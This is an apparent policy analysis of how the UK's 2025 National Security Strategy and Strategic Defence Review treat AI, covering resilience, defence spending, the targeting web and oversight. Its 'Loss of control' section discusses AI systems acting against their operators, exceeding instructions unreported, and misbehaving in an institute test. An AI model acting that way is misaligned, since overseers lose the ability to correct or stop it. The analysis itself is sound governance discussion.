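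The UK Resilience Academy, which opened in April 2025, trains people who respond to emergencies and is meant to scrutinise the government's plans. The Covid-19 Inquiry had recommended an independent body established by law, but the academy has no such legal basis. Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, told the Joint Committee that it would be useful but "does not solve the systemic problem". Darren Jones, for the Cabinet Office, was not concerned but promised to keep the matter under review.

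The committee could not tell whether the academy was examining anything beyond floods and power cuts. It listed war and attacks that use novel technologies among the "outstanding questions". In the government's June 2026 reply, published by the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, ministers agreed that the academy should check plans against the worst-case scenarios in the National Risk Register, the public list of dangers facing the country. They said it would convene several expert panels a year to read the plans, interview officials and recommend improvements. They did not say whether any panel would look at AI.

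A special panel of outside experts would be useful in finding out whether emergency plans could withstand an attack that uses AI. A hospital without power faces the same difficulties whether a storm or a hacker caused the blackout, which could be an argument against a special panel. However, an attacker can choose targets, and one using AI might hit hospitals, water companies and mobile networks in the same hour, then try again as engineers restore them. Plans that depend on one region or sector helping another could fail in those conditions.

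The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers still described as a bill in their June 2026 reply, is more concrete. It covers operators in energy, transport, health and water, as well as data and digital infrastructure and some digital services. They would have to meet security requirements, give notice of a harmful incident within 24 hours and submit a full report within 72 hours. These duties would help against AI-enabled attacks because they apply however the attacker wrote the malicious code. But they fall on organisations that run essential services, and the government's list does not include companies that only train AI models.

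The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that studies extreme risks, welcomed the strategy's emphasis on resilience. In its evidence to the committee, it proposed that operators of critical national infrastructure send their regulators regular assessments of their weaknesses, including stress tests. Regular assessments would suit AI threats well, because attackers' tools can improve a lot between reviews. The government did not take up the proposal in its reply, but offered to map the existing standards in each sector and look for gaps. That is a sensible first step, but it will not show whether a particular water company could survive an attack.

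### Whether the 1.5% buys anything new

The centre also complained that "opacity and inconsistency" in funding for public resilience made it impossible to work out how much investment was new. That is the central dispute over the 1.5% of GDP set aside for resilience and security within the 5% pledge.

In January 2026 Jones told the Joint Committee that the spending in 2027 would represent "things that we are currently doing", and that extra capability would come later. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research body, had already reported that, based on the government's statements, meeting the 1.5% target would not require any increase in total spending. Britain can therefore reach the target in 2027 by counting its spending in NATO's way, so reaching it will not be evidence that the country has become harder to attack.

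The government can reasonably reply that existing work still protects people and that its allies are counting in the same way. The figures are still hard to interpret. The biosecurity network, for example, should add real capability, but it was funded through the 2025 Spending Review, so it could count towards the target without being a result of it.

The committee asked ministers to set out the additional capabilities they planned by the NATO summit in July 2026. Ministers replied with NATO's definition of the spending and promised to report their figures to the alliance. In a later parliamentary debate, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cabinet Office*, a member speaking for the committee called the government "evasive" and warned of "an administrative exercise rather than genuine additional funding". A short list of projects that would not have gone ahead without the target would answer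 this criticism, but the government has not produced one.

### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. This risk fits awkwardly into the strategy, which the Cabinet Office organised around confrontation, competition and cooperation with other states. Hostile governments, terrorists and criminals act with a purpose, so Britain can try to deter or catch them. An AI system that is out of control might belong to a friendly company or a British hospital. Threatening retaliation would achieve nothing, and investigators might trace the attack to the victim's own system.

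Sovereign capability also offers limited protection, because a British model can go wrong in the same ways as an American one. A British owner could shut the model down without anyone else's permission, but only if they noticed the problem in time.

Other parts of the strategy apply better to this threat. Defences that keep out human intruders can also help to contain an AI agent, and a hospital that can work without its computers will cope regardless of what disabled them. But resilience deals with the consequences, and does not make anyone responsible for deciding whether a developer should release a model that its own staff cannot reliably control.

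The Joint Committee's summary of the threats does not address whether people can control a system once they have built it. Its closest reference is to the "uncontrolled pace" of emerging technologies, which is about how fast people develop them.

When asked about loss of control and related dangers, ministers have mostly pointed to the institute. In November 2025 a member of the Lords asked whether the government had assessed the national security risk from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the possibility "must be taken seriously" and that the institute was building the evidence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, went a little further in March 2026. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he said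 that the government was preparing for the possibility of very rapid AI progress and that the institute's work included autonomous systems. By June, ministers also stressed its research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend.

The institute is well placed to do this research, but it can only study incidents it learns about. Later in March 2026 an MP asked how it would learn of those involving autonomous systems in critical national infrastructure, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government says the cyber bill would require operators to report to their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, which works with the institute and could pass reports on. But the duty covers cyber incidents, so an AI agent that exceeds its instructions without breaking anything might never be reported.

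Evidence also has to lead to a decision, but none of the AI commitments techUK lists covers what ministers would do if the institute found a model its developers could not control. In October 2026 the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, an account of a model that had misbehaved during one of the institute's own tests.

On 30 November 2026 Burnham called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office), he warned that the world could be near a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on the subject.

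The 2025 strategy gives Burnham a basis for independent checks, because it keeps the institute going. It also gives him a basis for beneficial uses, which make up most of its AI commitments. It offers much less on human oversight. In 2025 ministers treated loss of control as something for the institute to study, but seventeen months after the strategy was published, the prime minister was asking other governments for an agreement to prevent it.

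## How the strategy and the Strategic Defence Review divide the work on AI

Most of the government's detailed plans for military AI are in the Strategic Defence Review (SDR), which it published three weeks before the National Security Strategy. Broadly, the SDR covers how the armed forces should use AI, and the strategy covers how the rest of government should build it, buy it and guard against it.

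### What the reviewers recommended

Keir Starmer commissioned the SDR in July 2024 and asked three outsiders to lead it: Lord Robertson, a former defence secretary and NATO secretary general; General Sir Richard Barrons, a retired army officer; and Fiona Hill, a foreign policy expert. *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (UK government, 2025) calls a shift towards AI and autonomy "an immediate priority" for the conventional (non-nuclear) forces. An autonomous system can carry out some of its tasks without a person directing each step.

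The Strategic Defence Review recommends a "high-low" mix, in which a few costly ships, tanks and jets work alongside many cheaper uncrewed machines. The reasoning is partly economic, because cheap weapons can now destroy or exhaust expensive ones, as the war in Ukraine has shown. The reviewers did not expect the machines to replace soldiers and saw no scope for cutting the number of regular troops.

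The largest AI project is a digital targeting web, which would link the sensors that find targets, the people who decide what to do about them, and the weapons that strike. The Strategic Defence Review called for it to be delivered in 2027, and John Healey, then defence secretary, promised more than £1 billion for it. The review also recommended that a Defence Uncrewed Systems Centre start work by February 2026 and that the Ministry of Defence spend at least 10% of its equipment procurement budget on novel technologies each year.

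The Strategic Defence Review also recommended a protected Defence AI Investment Fund. Protection matters because the ministry has a record of moving money away from such work. In Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025), a member of the review team recalls that Britain had "raided the future to pay for the past", with the ministry giving digital projects a low priority to fund long-running equipment programmes.

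In his foreword to the SDR, Healey was vaguer about autonomous systems, promising investment without giving a sum. HRFCA's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025), a copy of the official summary, includes a promise of "doubling investment" in autonomous systems this Parliament, but without a starting figure nobody can check whether the government has kept it.

The Strategic Defence Review also described forecasts for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental tasks, as "uncertain but shortening", and said the arrival of such AI would have profound implications for defence.

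### Two documents with different jobs

| | Strategic Defence Review | National Security Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide what the armed forces are for and how they should change | Set the government's overall aims for national security |
| Scope | Mainly the Ministry of Defence | All departments |
| Authors | Three external reviewers, working with officials | The Cabinet Office, with John Bew leading the work |
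| Detail | 62 recommendations, several with dates | General commitments, with most of the detail in other documents |
| Main AI content | Targeting, drones, automation of office work | Compute, AI companies, wider adoption, testing of frontier AI |

The strategy repeats the SDR's general aim of getting AI into defence faster. Matthew Savill of RUSI found "few surprises" in the strategy for people who follow defence. His colleague Louise Marie Hurel said much the same about cyber security, where the government mainly restated existing roles, such as the National Cyber Force's support for military operations.

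The AI measures that the strategy adds to the Strategic Defence Review come from outside defence: national computing power, the Sovereign AI Unit, the AI Security Institute, and the National Cyber Security Centre's help in securing AI systems. The review had left most of this work to others. It asked the Ministry of Defence to take part in the AI Opportunities Action Plan "wherever possible", with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in the lead.

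This division is sensible because soldiers should not run civilian research or the testing of commercial chatbots. But the armed forces need the same chips and engineers as everyone else. By 2026 the Ministry of Defence was calling compute "a critical limiting factor" and promising to align its plans with the government's UK AI Hardware Plan, but that does not settle which project goes first if a military one and a medical one need the same machines.

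### Does it matter which came first?

The 2025 Strategic Defence Review came out before the National Security Strategy. Governments usually publish the broad strategy first or at the same time as the defence review. The 2010 strategy came out a day before that year's defence review, the 2015 government combined the two, and the Integrated Review of 2021 came out less than a week before its defence paper.

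Saferworld, a peacebuilding charity, and the Rethinking Security network argued to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy that the strategy favours hard power over preventing conflict. They attributed this partly to the government having already settled its military plans in the Strategic Defence Review, which was published first. The Joint Committee partly agreed, concluding that the order of publication "may have led to" too little attention to the effects of cutting soft power, including aid.

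Savill was more favourable. He thought the order unusual but welcomed the strategy for putting the SDR in the "fuller context" of the whole national security system.

Both views are reasonable, but the critics probably put too much weight on the order in which the documents were published. Starmer announced the rise in defence spending, and the aid cut that would pay for it, in February 2025, months before either document appeared. Baroness Chapman, the development minister, later told MPs that there "was a need to find money quickly to commit to defence". Even if the strategy had been published first, it would have had to work within that spending decision.

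The order of publication may have mattered more for AI. Healey accepted all 62 of the SDR's recommendations when he published it, so by the time the strategy came out, ministers had already promised a targeting web and an AI fund. Redirecting some of that money to testing frontier AI or protecting hospitals from cyberattacks would have been awkward. Coming second, the strategy could more easily explain the military plans than change them, though officials worked on the two documents over the same period and may have discussed such choices in private.

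### Dates, owners and an absent minister

The SDR is much easier to check than the strategy because it sets dates for the targeting web, the Uncrewed Systems Centre, and the automation of at least 20% of the ministry's work in human resources, finance and commercial functions (by July 2028). But RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* points out that most of the targets, with exceptions such as the targeting web, are for setting up institutions and processes. The ministry could therefore open the Uncrewed Systems Centre on time and still have too few drones.

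techUK and Cunning Running Software, a small defence supplier, complained to the Joint Committee that the strategy lacked delivery dates. The committee accepted that ministers might have private milestones, and good security reasons for not publishing them, but said that this made it hard to hold the government to account.

Responsibility is also clearer for the SDR than for the strategy. Under the Ministry of Defence's reforms, each SDR recommendation has an owner within a structure led by four senior figures. The ministry must report to Parliament every year on its spending plans, with the first report due by July 2027. For the strategy, the government relies on "lead departments", each handling the risks in its own area, but the only role clear to the committee was that of the Security Minister in the Home Office.

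The science department refused to send a minister to the January 2026 hearing, arguing that each department leads within its own remit. That is a fair reason for not answering questions about drones but a poor one for missing the hearing altogether, because the department is responsible for the AI Security Institute and leads on the action plan behind much of the strategy's AI programme. The committee said the refusal had strengthened its concerns. It had also been unable to question the National Security Adviser in public, though its predecessors had done so in every previous parliament.

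In its reply to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, the government said it had assigned objectives to departments internally, and that these departments must report periodically on progress and deal with any shortcomings. Ministers agreed that they should attend hearings when called, but wanted the government to confirm who was best placed to speak.

This arrangement could work well inside government, but an MP who wants to know why a new supercomputer is late still has to guess which minister to ask, and the government can choose a different minister to answer.

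### The digital targeting web, from promise to exercise

One of these commitments is the targeting web, which is meant to let any suitable sensor pass information to any suitable weapon. Each service has tended to run its own networks, so a ship that detects a threat may struggle to pass the details to the aircraft best placed to deal with it. Army Technology quotes an example from the SDR in which a sensor on a ship or in space identifies a target and an F-35 jet, a drone or a cyberattack then disables it.

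AI can help at each stage of targeting. Software can search satellite images for vehicles, combine them with reports from other sensors, and suggest which weapon could reach the target soonest. The government calls those who carry out the middle stage "deciders". Speed is the main attraction, but it is also the main danger, because an officer with ten seconds to approve a suggestion may not have time to judge it properly.

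Healey announced the project in May 2025 in the UK government's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities*. A few days later the reviewers made it the ministry's single "digital mission". They hoped that one goal with a deadline would succeed where earlier efforts to connect the forces had failed. The first budget was unclear, because the full SDR gives the figure as "more than £1bn" and the two-page summary gives it as "up to £1bn".

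The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) allocates £1.8 billion to the web over the four years to 2029/30. It allocates a further £5.5 billion to the "digital backbone", the networks and computing services the web depends on. The £1.8 billion is 80% more than the earlier promise, but the two figures may cover different periods, so the web's budget has not necessarily grown by that much.

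Parts of the digital targeting web already work. According to Janes (2026), the army used the web in an exercise called Arrcade Strike in May 2026, as part of Project Asgard, the army's own AI-enabled targeting programme. The web needs a secret-level cloud to share classified data, and the Ministry of Defence expected to have a basic version later in 2026.

An army exercise is still a much smaller test than connecting all the services in a war. Healey had told readers of the SDR that the web would be "delivered in 2027", but the plan's chapter on the web does not repeat that date. The government lists bringing the web to "full operating capability" among its investments for 2030 to 2035, when it plans to spend at least £17 billion on the web and the backbone together. The forces could still have a useful first version by 2027, and releasing one before the full system would be normal for a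 large software project.

### What the Defence Investment Plan gives to AI

The Defence Investment Plan was supposed to turn the SDR into a budget by autumn 2025. It came out on 30 June 2026. AsiaOne's *Britain sets out a plan for future defence* (2026) describes repeated delays while military leaders and the Treasury argued over the cost. By then Healey had resigned and Dan Jarvis was defence secretary.

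The chapter on AI has four named budget lines, which add up to £300 million over four years, or about 0.1% of the plan's £298 billion:

- £100 million for Taskforce RAID, short for Rapid AI Delivery
- £100 million for Project FRONTIER, which develops AI to support decisions and prepares the ministry for "Transformational AI"
- £80 million for software to help army commanders make decisions
- £20 million for analysing data from underwater surveillance

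That understates the total, because AI is also part of the targeting web, new aircraft and many other programmes. In a separate breakdown of novel technology, the UK government puts spending on "AI and autonomy" at £380 million in 2026/27, rising to £1.3 billion in 2029/30. It also plans to spend over £5 billion on autonomous systems over the four years, including £1.1 billion for hunting mines at sea and £220 million for up to 24 armed drones that will operate alongside Apache helicopters.

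The protected AI fund appears to have become Taskforce RAID, which the government's summary calls the "AI investment fund". The taskforce reports directly to the head of the armed forces and works in sprints of six to nine months on problems such as military planning and drone swarms. Its ringfenced budget averages £25 million a year, enough to test a lot of software but not to equip an army with it.

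On paper, the ministry exceeds the 10% target for novel technology, with 12% of equipment procurement in the first two years and 16% by 2029/30. But the largest category over the four years is "Other", at about £3.9 billion. Without it, the share would be roughly 7% in 2026/27 and 8% in 2027/28. Some of this "other" technology may be very advanced, but the ministry should say what it is if it wants credit for meeting the target.

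techUK (2026) called the plan "genuine progress" on technology. The House of Lords Library reports broad support for its direction, along with doubts about whether the money and the arrangements for delivery are sufficient. The ministry itself describes the figures as indicative and says that it may defer or cancel programmes.

Funding for military AI is further along than the rules for using it. The Ministry of Defence says it will set out policies on "Dependable AI" and responsible use, and a new strategic approach to AI, while RAID's sprints are meant to produce results within months. It would be better to have the policies first, especially for armed systems, because rules are easier to apply to a drone while engineers are still designing it.

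Alongside the plan, ministers announced a separate £115 million to defend Britain against threats from AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *£15 billion new funding boost to transform Armed Forces* (2026), the money will pay for work on biosecurity and on the risks from autonomous AI agents. The separate funding follows the same division between using AI in the forces and protecting the country from it. In practice the two overlap, because a military agent can also go wrong, and the Ministry of Defence will be responsible for stopping it.
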